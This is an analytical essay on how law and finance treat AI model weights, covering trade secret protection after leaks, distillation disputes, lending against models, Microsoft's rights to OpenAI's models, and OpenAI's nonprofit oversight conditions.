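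Negligence law can be stricter. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry didn't have them. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A victim of an attack with stolen weights could make the same argument if they could prove where the attacker got the model.

The penalty for failing the trade secret test is also badly suited to dangerous models. A careless owner loses its claim, which does nothing for the people the leaked model puts at risk and gives whoever copied the weights one less reason to stop using or sharing them.

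### What an owner can do after a leak

About a week after Meta began sharing LLaMA with researchers in February 2023, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and others copied the files to many sites. The person who leaks a secret remains liable, and anyone who receives it knowing where it came from may be liable too, but a court will not protect information that is already public. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to order a man to remove code for unlocking DVDs, because so many people had already posted it that it was probably no longer secret.

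That left Meta with copyright. Under American law, a website that receives a takedown notice must promptly remove the file to keep its protection from liability. If the person who posted it formally objects, the site puts the file back after 10 to 14 working days unless the sender of the notice goes to court. In court, Meta would have had to prove that copyright covers weights, which is doubtful for the reasons given earlier, and losing would have weakened every other developer's notices too. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks before the release, which no law required it to do. Meta published its next model, Llama 2, openly the following month.

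Mistral handled its 2024 leak differently. An anonymous user had posted the model as "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a Mistral customer. He did not demand the model's removal, but suggested on the site that the user might credit Mistral. A copyright claim would have been even weaker than Meta's, because Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2. Mistral might have sued the customer for breach of contract, but damages would not have brought back the copies.

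### Distillation without a stolen file

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that in the same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

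Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Its complaint is about the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the evasion of its ban on use from China. A court would have several legal theories to consider:

- **Contract.** The developers broke terms they had accepted, but Anthropic would have to prove its losses and enforce a judgment in China.
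- **Copyright.** This is probably the weakest claim, since no human wrote Claude's answers.
- **Computer misuse.** In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the main federal hacking law narrowly, so breaking a website's terms is probably not enough. Getting around a block after the owner has withdrawn permission might be, as an appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016).
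- **Trade secrets.** Studying a product to work out how it was made is lawful, but obtaining a secret through misrepresentation is not.

The trade secret theory has some support in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. An appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote, because together the quotes reproduced a large part of a secret database. Anthropic could argue that 16 million answers similarly reveal much of what makes Claude valuable. But the quotes in *Compulife* were entries from the database, and Claude's answers are not pieces of its weights, so a court would have to accept that a model's abilities can be a trade secret even when the owner sells access to them.

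Foreign defendants are another obstacle, even in ordinary theft cases. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped an economic espionage case against the Chinese state-owned Pangang group after 15 years. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* concludes that a criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result.

The US government has turned to measures that do not need a court. The White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In February 2026 the government first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a sanctions law signed in January 2023. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that lawsuits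 and prosecutions often fail when the thief or the beneficiary is abroad. The president must choose at least five penalties for foreign entities he identifies under the Act, from a list that includes freezing their property.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its early backer MiraclePlus and three related entities. It found that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets", according to ABC News. This fits poorly with Chhabria's view that Ding never turned the documents into a product, but the department did not have to prove its finding to a jury. China's commerce ministry objected and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The government could sanction distillers under the same law only if it treated distillation as trade secret theft, and it remains unsettled whether distillation qualifies.

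### When secrecy protects the owner from scrutiny

Companies can use trade secrecy to withhold a model from people with good reasons to examine it. A Wisconsin court considered a computer-generated risk score when it sentenced Eric Loomis, who could not check how the software had weighed the facts about him because the company behind it treated its method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence but required warnings about such scores in future cases. In civil lawsuits, judges can order a company to show secrets to the other side's lawyers and experts, but they usually forbid those people to tell anyone else. A plaintiff may therefore learn that a model is dangerous without being able to warn the public.

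The 2016 Act gives whistleblowers some immunity from trade secret law. They are not liable for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. An employer that fails to mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee.

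The immunity does not protect an engineer at an AI company who shares trade secrets with a journalist or an outside safety researcher, and it does not excuse breaking into files. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), a judge refused to dismiss a case against an employee who had taken documents to his lawyer, because he had not yet shown that he met the conditions for immunity. Most importantly, weak protection for weights may be dangerous without being illegal, in which case the engineer has nothing to report under the Act.

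California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, partly fills this gap. Large developers may not use contracts to stop employees who manage serious safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, even if the company has broken no law. The Act allows more secrecy in what developers publish. They may remove trade secrets from their safety documents if they describe and justify the omission and keep the full version for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a frontier model and the developer would have no duty to report it under this provision until someone was hurt.

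The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026, it has let the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose models and access to the models themselves for evaluation. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so a company cannot refuse an inspection merely because it would reveal them. The same confidentiality means the public may never see the full results.

American companies have a constitutional argument against compulsory disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without compensation. Elon Musk's company xAI relied on this principle when it sued in December 2025 to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. But the court in *Monsanto* found no taking where Monsanto had submitted its data knowing that the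 government might disclose it. A legislature that announces its disclosure rules before a developer trains a model is therefore in a stronger position than one that demands the secrets afterwards.

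## xAI's secured debt and lending against models

In June 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, borrowed $5 billion against collateral. It is unclear whether that collateral included Grok's weights. American law allows a developer to pledge a model, but most lenders prefer chips, because a model loses its value within months and a borrower who hands over the weights can keep a copy.

### What xAI pledged

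xAI sold $3 billion of secured notes, which paid 12.5% a year and were due in 2030, according to Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*. It also took out $2 billion of "first-lien" loans, as Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* describes them, meaning that no other lender ranked ahead on the collateral. Investors were not eager at first. Reuters' *Musk's xAI extends deadline and ups yield on bonds following lukewarm demand* (2025) reported that xAI had raised the interest rate on the notes from 12% and given investors three more days to decide. At the higher rate investors wanted more of the debt than was on offer, according to a statement from Morgan Stanley, which arranged the deal, quoted by Palyekar and Kaur, in *Musk's xAI raises $5 billion each in fresh debt and equity*.

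SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and had to describe this debt when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the debt notes of its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, SpaceX states that older loans to X, the social media company xAI had acquired, were secured by nearly everything X owned. For xAI's own debt, SpaceX names the subsidiaries that guaranteed repayment but not the collateral. GLAS (2025), the noteholders' trustee, does not describe the collateral in its announcement either.

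First-lien lenders to a young technology company usually take a claim on substantially all of its assets. If xAI's lenders did so, and the borrowing subsidiary owned Grok, the claim probably covered its weights, although loan agreements often exclude particular assets. In August 2025, two months after the deal, xAI published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5. A lender counting on selling that model would have objected, so the lenders presumably either had no claim on it or thought it was worth little.

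SpaceX's accounts don't show what Grok might have been worth as collateral. SpaceX treats the cost of training Grok as a research expense, and its list of intangible assets at the end of 2025 has no line for a trained model. The nearest item is $11 million of "existing technology".

### Repayment before the listing

The secured debt lasted about eight months. On 2 March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan to be replaced by longer-term finance. It used most of the money to repay the lenders of X and xAI, which cost $18.9 billion in total, including about $1.2 billion in penalties for early repayment. The holders of xAI's notes received a penalty of $518 million, about 17 cents for each dollar they had lent. The Standard's *Elon Musk's X, xAI plan to repay US$17.5 billion in debt* explains that the noteholders had expected to earn interest for at least two years.

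The bridge loan was unsecured. In June, the month it listed on the stock market, SpaceX also sold $25 billion of unsecured notes at rates from 5.35% to 6.65% (SpaceX, 2026). SpaceX said in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026) that it intended to repay the bridge loan with the proceeds.

The refinancing made sense despite its $518 million penalty. xAI's notes cost $375 million a year in interest at 12.5%. Borrowing the same amount at 5.35%, the rate on SpaceX's five-year notes, costs about $160 million a year, so the saving covers the penalty in roughly two and a half years. Investors accepted less than half the interest rate, without any collateral, because SpaceX earned billions from its satellite internet business. They evidently thought a stronger borrower protected them better than whatever collateral xAI had pledged.

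A lender's claim on collateral ends once the borrower has repaid the debt and the lender has no commitment to lend more. Any claim these lenders had on Grok's weights therefore ended in March 2026.

### Pledging a model under Article 9

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every American state has adopted with small variations, covers loans secured by most property other than land. A security interest is the lender's right to take or sell the collateral after a default. The lender gets this right once it has lent the money, the borrower has rights in the collateral, and the borrower has signed an agreement that describes it.

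The security agreement must reasonably identify the collateral. "All the borrower's assets" is too vague, but "all general intangibles" is enough. General intangibles are a broad category of non-physical property that includes software and almost certainly weights. A careful lender would also list each model by name and version, the copies saved during training, and the code needed to run them. The agreement can cover property the borrower acquires later, so a new model can become collateral as soon as the borrower has trained it.

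A borrower can pledge only the rights it has. Article 9 may let it pledge a licence to another company's model even if the licence forbids transfer, but the lender generally can't use or sell that model without the licensor's consent. Steffen Schellschmidt, a lawyer quoted in Global Finance's *Private Credit's Next Bet*, says that lenders in Europe have to spend considerable sums investigating who owns a borrower's software, and that most prefer patents and trademarks as collateral.

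The lender then files a short public notice, usually in the state where the borrower is incorporated. This protects its claim against other creditors, and the first lender to file generally has priority. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Intellectual Property Collateral and the Governance of Innovation Finance* warns that a lender that does not file can end up as an unsecured creditor if the borrower goes bankrupt. The notice needs only the names of the parties and an indication of the collateral, for which "all assets" is acceptable. Anyone can search these notices, but a regulator who found one would not learn which models the lender could claim or how much it had lent.

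Registered copyrights have a separate rule. In *In re Peregrine Entertainment* (1990), a federal court in California held that a lender must record its claim on a registered copyright at the US Copyright Office. In *In re World Auxiliary Power* (2002), an appeals court held that a state filing is enough if the copyright is unregistered. Because copyright protection for weights is doubtful, a state filing should normally be enough for them. But if the borrower has registered the code that runs the model, a lender that filed only with the state could lose its claim on the code while keeping its claim on the weights. A lender is safest if it files in both places and requires the borrower to report any new registration.

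### What a lender can take

The loan agreement defines default, which can mean a missed payment or any other broken promise. After a default, the lender may sell, lease or license the collateral without first going to court. It must notify the borrower and certain other lenders, and for a business loan ten days' notice is normally enough. Every aspect of the sale must be "commercially reasonable". The lender may bid at a public auction but usually can't buy the collateral in a private sale unless prices for that kind of collateral are widely quoted. If the sale doesn't cover the debt, the borrower still owes the rest. A borrower can halt this process by filing for bankruptcy, after which the lender needs the court's permission to sell.

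A lender can repossess a truck from the street if it does so peacefully. It can't break into a borrower's servers to copy a model, so it needs either the borrower's cooperation or a court order. Even then it receives only a copy, and the borrower may keep others.

The buyer at a foreclosure sale also acquires the borrower's legal rights in the model, but these may not be enough to stop the borrower from using it. Patents are better collateral in this respect because their owner can stop others from using an invention, even people who developed it independently. Technology companies gained this right when they bought the patents of the bankrupt Nortel Networks for about $4.5 billion, a deal that CLS Blue Sky Blog describes. Trade secret law, by contrast, forbids only improper acquisition, disclosure or use, so a borrower that trained the model itself could argue that it had done nothing improper.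 The loan agreement should therefore require the borrower to delete its copies and stop using the model after a sale.

Under Article 9, a customer that takes a non-exclusive licence in good faith, in the ordinary course of the developer's business, keeps its rights after a foreclosure. A cloud company with such a licence could lawfully keep its copy and go on running it, no matter who bought the model.

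Buyers will pay less if they doubt that they will be the only holder. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to a sole holder, but only $400 million if the borrower secretly continues to use it. A buyer who thinks there is a 40% chance of that should bid at most:

0.6 × $1,000 million + 0.4 × $400 million = $760 million

### A loan that outlasts its collateral

The falling value of the model is an even bigger problem. Suppose a lender provides $3 billion against a model appraised at $4 billion, and the model's value halves every six months. After *t* months it is worth

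$4 billion × (1/2)^(*t*/6)

The table compares this with a $3 billion loan against $4 billion of chips that lose a quarter of their value each year. In both cases the borrower pays only interest.

| Months | Model's value | Loan as share of model's value | Chips' value | Loan as share of chips' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.0 billion | 75% | $4.0 billion | 75% |
| 6 | $2.0 billion | 150% | $3.5 billion | 87% |
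| 12 | $1.0 billion | 300% | $3.0 billion | 100% |
| 18 | $0.5 billion | 600% | $2.6 billion | 115% |

The model is worth less than the loan after about two and a half months. After a year, it is worth $1 billion, a third of what the borrower owes. By comparison, xAI's notes had a five-year term.

Sidley's *The lucrative AI debt market* suggests that lenders could adapt a covenant (a binding promise in a loan agreement) common in property lending, which requires the loan to stay within a set share of the collateral's value. Sidley's sample clause sets the limit at 80%. The borrower in the example would exceed that limit after about 17 days. To stay within it, the borrower would have to repay $1.4 billion in the first six months and $800 million in the next six, and a company able to do that would have little need for the loan.

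A lender can partly protect itself against a model's falling value by taking a claim on future models as well. As long as the developer keeps training good models, each one replaces the value the last one lost. But a developer is most likely to default when its new models have failed or it can no longer afford to train any, and then the lender is left with the old ones. Bankruptcy also generally stops the lender's claim from extending to models the company trains afterwards.

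### Why chips make better collateral

A lender can count chips, record their serial numbers and check on site that they are still there. If the borrower defaults, the lender can seize the chips and sell them to one of the many companies that need computing power. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as collateral. Its lenders have relied on income from its customer contracts as well as the chips' resale price.

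xAI has financed its chips separately. In August 2025 Apollo, an investment firm, was in talks to lead about $12 billion of lending to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, according to 9fin's *Apollo in talks to lead $12bn private debt package*. SpaceX reports that an xAI subsidiary later sold AI hardware to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder is a SpaceX director, and leased it back. Accountants treated these deals as loans, and SpaceX still owed about $9 billion on them at the end of March 2026, after it had repaid the secured notes.

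Data centres can serve as collateral too. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025) reported that a company owned by the cryptocurrency miner TeraWulf and the cloud start-up Fluidstack offered $1.28 billion of secured notes to build part of a data centre in Texas. Google had agreed to cover some of Fluidstack's lease payments if necessary. The noteholders could therefore rely on the building and Google's support for repayment, and did not need to value a model.

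Better collateral can lower a loan's interest rate. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting within a year, and safe government bonds pay 4%. A lender that would recover a third of its money after a default must charge about 11.9% to earn 4% on average. If it would recover nine-tenths, it only has to charge about 5.6%.

Chips are also safer for a lender to sell than weights, because the old owner can't keep a copy. However, a lender that repossesses whole servers might accidentally take model weights saved on their drives. A chip loan should require the borrower or an independent specialist to wipe or destroy the drives before the servers leave the building.

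### How lenders could improve security

A lender whose collateral is a secret has some reason to make sure it stays secret. The lender could require the borrower to keep a list of every copy of the weights, meet one of RAND's security levels, report any theft and ask permission before publishing a model. It could also send specialists to inspect the servers. This would be an advantage over trade secret law, because a lender can insist on precautions before it lends any money, while a court may not examine them until after a theft.

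The lender's stake in preventing theft is limited, however, because it loses from a theft only if the borrower defaults and the stolen model then sells for less. If a theft would cut the sale price by $600 million and the chance of default is 10%, the lender's expected loss is $60 million. The owner in the earlier security example stood to lose $10 billion, and society $100 billion. A theft that pushed the borrower towards bankruptcy would hurt the lender more, but the lender, like the owner, would not bear the harm to outsiders.

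Inspection requirements would also be hard to enforce. If a borrower fails an inspection, the lender can declare a default and demand the whole $3 billion, but that could bankrupt the company and leave the lender with a model worth much less than the loan. The lender would probably grant a waiver instead, as SpaceX's banks did after it bought xAI, whose debts put SpaceX in technical default on its own credit line. A milder penalty, such as an extra quarter of a percentage point of interest until the borrower fixes the problem, would cost the borrower only $7.5 million a year, which might be less than the cost of fixing its security.

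Insurers could add a second check on how well borrowers protect their models. *As intangible assets grow, IP-backed lending gains traction in US* (Scherer, 2026) describes policies that pay a lender if selling the intellectual property behind a loan doesn't raise enough to repay it. Randy Sidhu, whose company provides this insurance, says the company has seen strong trade secret portfolios but refuses more deals than it accepts. An insurer that had to cover a fall in a model's value would have a reason to ask how well the borrower protected it, although the insured lender would then have less reason to ask.

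Lenders can also make a company less safe when it runs short of money. CLS Blue Sky Blog explains that lenders often gain influence over a struggling borrower, for instance by offering rescue loans on strict conditions. They might press the company to cut spending, including on security staff. A standard promise not to dispose of collateral could also prevent a developer from deleting a model it now considers dangerous, unless the agreement made an exception.

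### How lending could spread copies

A lender that wants to avoid depending on the borrower's cooperation could ask for a copy of the weights to be held in escrow by a third party, which would release it after a default. Software customers have long used escrow for source code in case a supplier fails. Holding weights in escrow creates one more place from which they could be stolen. The escrow agent would also need each new version, since a copy six months out of date would be worth only half as much in the example. Encryption reduces the risk of theft, especially if the agent and the borrower each hold part of the key, but the lender would then depend on the borrower's cooperation again.

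Frequent valuations could also give more people access to the weights, although appraisers hardly ever need it. A lender that enforces an 80% limit on a fast-ageing model may need an appraisal every few weeks. Appraisers can test the model through an API and estimate its income from the borrower's sales records, as in the royalty method described earlier. Roy D'Souza, a valuer whom Scherer interviewed, says lenders mainly want to know who would buy the collateral, why, and how much the lender would recover. Possible bidders can also test the model through an API.

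The sale is the most dangerous stage. Article 9 requires the lender to sell in a commercially reasonable way, but it does not require the buyer to be able to protect a model or to have good intentions. The lender will want the highest bid, which might come from a company with poor security or one acting for a foreign government. Export controls and government reviews of foreign investment could block some of these buyers, but a careless American buyer might face no such review. If nobody makes a good offer, the lender may bid for the model, so an investment fund without a security team could end up owning it.

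A lender that turned down the highest bid for safety reasons might worry that the borrower would sue. The parties can reduce this risk in advance, because Article 9 lets them agree on standards for a reasonable sale as long as these are not manifestly unreasonable. For example, they could agree to accept bids only from companies that meet a particular security level. With fewer possible bidders, the lender would probably charge more interest or lend less.

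### Moving a model into a separate company

Some lenders want their collateral in a separate company that is unlikely to go bankrupt with the borrower. Airlines used this method during the pandemic, when they had already pledged many of their other assets. United Airlines raised $6.8 billion in 2020 against its frequent-flyer scheme. Frank Azzopardi, a Davis Polk lawyer whom Scherer interviewed, explains that airlines moved the schemes into separate companies, which then backed the bonds. In a typical deal, the separate company owns the scheme's brand and customer data and licenses them back to the airline. Even if the airline goes bankrupt, it has to keep paying for the licence or lose one of its most profitable businesses.

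Azzopardi says the method suits any intellectual property that a company needs to stay in business, which would include a developer's best model. The developer could transfer its rights in the weights to a new subsidiary and license them back. The file can stay on the same servers, so the transfer need not create another copy. However, the subsidiary's lenders would have first claim on the model's value.

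Suppose a developer owes $2 billion to suppliers and other unsecured creditors. It has a model worth $1.5 billion and other assets worth $1 billion. It borrows a further $1.2 billion, spends the money and fails before any of these values changes. The table shows what creditors would receive, ignoring legal costs.

| | New loan is unsecured | New loan is to a subsidiary that owns the model |
|---|---|---|
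| New lenders, owed $1.2 billion | $0.94 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Other creditors, owed $2 billion | $1.56 billion | $1.3 billion |

The other creditors lose about $260 million because of the separate company, though an ordinary pledge of the model would have divided the money the same way. Unlike a pledge, the separate company keeps the model outside the developer's bankruptcy estate, so the lenders may be able to sell it without waiting for the bankruptcy court.

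Global Finance describes how the clothing retailer J. Crew moved intellectual property it had already pledged into a subsidiary that its loan restrictions did not cover, then borrowed against the same property again. Lenders responded with covenants known as "J. Crew blockers". In February 2026 Xerox raised another $450 million by moving pledged intellectual property into a joint venture. Xerox held only 49% of the venture, too little for it to count as a subsidiary, so the company's loan restrictions did not apply. Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's X and xAI plan to fully repay $17.5 billion* (2026) reports that xAI had revised its debt terms to restrict transfers of assets and cap its secured borrowing, which suggests that its lenders wanted similar protection.

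Suppliers can refuse to deal with a developer that has moved its best model to a subsidiary, or demand payment in advance. People the model later injures can't protect themselves this way. If they sue the developer, they may find that the subsidiary owns its most valuable asset and that lenders have a prior claim on it. They could also sue the subsidiary, but it might reply that it only held legal rights and made no decisions about the product. Courts can reverse a transfer if the company made it to cheat its creditors, or if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. To use the second ground, the injured people would have to prove what the model was worth on the day of the transfer.

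## Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and who controls the copies

A lender can take a borrower's model only after a default, but Microsoft has had rights to OpenAI's models since it first invested in the company. Its current licence runs through 2032. Other cloud companies also run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their servers. Each of them has to keep the weights safe, and a developer that wants to withdraw a dangerous model may need their cooperation. OpenAI's situation is more complicated because it began as a nonprofit and still has legal duties to the public.

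### What Microsoft received

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. According to Fortune (2025), it received extensive rights over OpenAI's work in return for providing the costly cloud computing the work required. As of January 2025, according to Microsoft (2025), the contract ran through 2030 and let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and infrastructure in products such as Copilot, its AI assistant.

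Microsoft's licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board was responsible for deciding when the company had achieved AGI, so it could in principle have kept the most powerful models from Microsoft.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business, and again in April 2026. The table compares the terms announced by Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026).

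| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until an expert panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |

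The October agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models. These rights last until 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Research includes models intended only for internal use. For other models, the weights, architecture and code for running them do not count as research, and Microsoft keeps its rights to them. The licence excludes OpenAI's consumer hardware. Microsoft did not mention the panel or the research rights in April, so it is unclear whether those terms still apply.

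Microsoft also owned about 27% of the reorganised OpenAI in October 2025, a stake worth roughly $135 billion for which it had invested $13.8 billion, according to GeekWire. OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Prior (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and that OpenAI still owed it $6 billion. That revenue includes the share of its own revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, which is 20% according to Quartz (2026).

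### What a licence adds to shares

When a company fails, its shareholders are paid last, and their shares don't entitle them to use its technology. If Microsoft had owned only shares and OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would have lost its investment and might have had to switch off Copilot until it found another model. With a licence and a working copy, it could go on selling Copilot. New share sales also can't dilute a licence. They reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to 27% but not its right to use the models.

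US bankruptcy law also protects a licensee if a bankrupt developer abandons the licence. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code generally lets the licensee keep using the intellectual property as it stood when the case began, as long as it pays any royalties it owes. The section covers trade secrets, so it probably covers weights, but it does not require the bankrupt company to supply newer models.

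Microsoft had reason to think about its rights to OpenAI's models on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow unless the board resigned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the journalist Kara Swisher that customers didn't need to worry if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said. Altman was back in his job by November 22.

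Nadella was reassuring customers during a crisis, so he had a motive to sound confident. The licence would have kept existing products running, but Microsoft would soon have needed people who could train successor models. The employees' threat made his claim believable, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff four months later.

### Who runs the copies

According to Microsoft's Azure documentation, the company hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment, separately from OpenAI's own services. Amazon describes a similar arrangement for Bedrock, the service through which it sells access to Claude. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies it into accounts that its Bedrock team operates and the developer can't access. This keeps customers' prompts private from the developer. It also leaves Amazon's staff, not Anthropic's, to guard that copy of Claude from day to day.

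A company can sell access to a model without holding a copy of it. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft has added Claude to parts of Copilot. When Microsoft began doing so in September 2025, it told customers that Anthropic's models ran outside the environments Microsoft managed. Under that arrangement, Microsoft's own staff do not have a copy of the model that they could lose.

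More companies are hosting OpenAI's models. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026, OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents. Amazon has since completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of about 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. PPC Land notes that because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, OpenAI can grant comparable rights to other companies.

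These arrangements create different risks. When OpenAI rents servers, its engineers can control the software and encryption keys, while the cloud company controls the buildings and machines. When a cloud company sells the model as its own service, its staff may control all of these.

It is common to say that protection is only as strong as the weakest holder. The position is slightly worse than that, because every holder adds some risk. If the chances of theft from three holders are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

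1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

Suppose the developer and one host have each spent $347 million on security, the best amount for the owner in the earlier example, so each has a 4.5% risk. A second host has spent $100 million and has a 10% risk. The table shows two ways to improve on this.

| Change | Extra spending | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 18% |
| The developer raises its spending to $1,314 million | $967 million | 15% |
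| The weaker host raises its spending to $347 million | $247 million | 13% |

The developer gets more protection by improving the weaker host's security than by spending four times as much on its own security. It can do this only if its contract lets it set security standards for the host and check that the host meets them.

Large cloud companies have big security teams, but they also attract the most capable attackers. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. A government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Attackers of this kind might also want the weights of a frontier model.

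In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security commitments. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies, and he doubted that it could stop a determined team inside Amazon, Google or Microsoft from copying weights that ran on that company's machines. He had no evidence that any such team had tried, and a cloud company caught doing so would lose the trust of every other customer. But his basic point is sound, because a developer can't be much more secure than the companies whose hardware it uses.

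Anthropic's 2025 safety policy did require the company to document how models in a partner's environment would meet its standards. The same year, it published a design with the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, that would let a host run weights without being able to read them:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the host.
2. A protected part of the host's hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running.
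3. A key service checks the record and releases the decryption key only if the software is on an approved list.
4. The hardware decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where the host's administrators can't see them.

This would make an insider's job much harder, although researchers have repeatedly found flaws in hardware of this type, particularly when an attacker has physical access to the machine. Publishing the design also doesn't show that every host of Claude uses it.

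### A charity's claim on the technology

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware. A charity has to use its property for its stated purpose, and the state attorney general can go to court if it doesn't. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, in effect represents everyone. OpenAI has long carried out most of its work through a for-profit subsidiary. The charity's most valuable assets are therefore its shares in that subsidiary and its control over the business, not the model weights.

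In December 2024 OpenAI proposed splitting into an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate nonprofit for philanthropy. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, the nonprofit would have had no explicit role in AI safety or security. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan.

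The conditions set by the Delaware and California attorneys general appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits. The company must give the foundation reasonable access to its models and research free of charge. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the foundation also kept shares worth about $130 billion and will receive more if the company reaches a certain valuation.

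One condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions, including how to protect the weights. Directors whose mission is to benefit humanity should count everyone's losses from a theft, which in the earlier security example would raise the budget from $347 million to about $1.3 billion. No ordinary company has such a duty. The duty is hard to enforce, however, because directors can argue that the mission needs money and that a cheaper security programme leaves more for research.

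The conditions also leave gaps in the control of copies. The company needs the foundation's written approval to sell material assets, but a non-exclusive licence is probably not a sale, so the company may be able to give another company a copy of its best model without approval. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, but not before it consents to a sale of assets. The safety committee oversees OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", which do not include Microsoft.

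Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The two boards were to have almost the same members at first, and at least two foundation directors were to be off the company's board within a year. The nonprofit's best-known attempt to assert its control was firing Altman, who was reinstated five days later. Still, the attorneys general can now cite specific written promises, and OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes over the promises made to California.

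### How Musk's lawsuit ended

In 2024, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He argued that the roughly $38 million he had donated came with a binding promise to keep OpenAI a charity. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and order the defendants to pay as much as $150 billion to a charitable trust. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break the promise.

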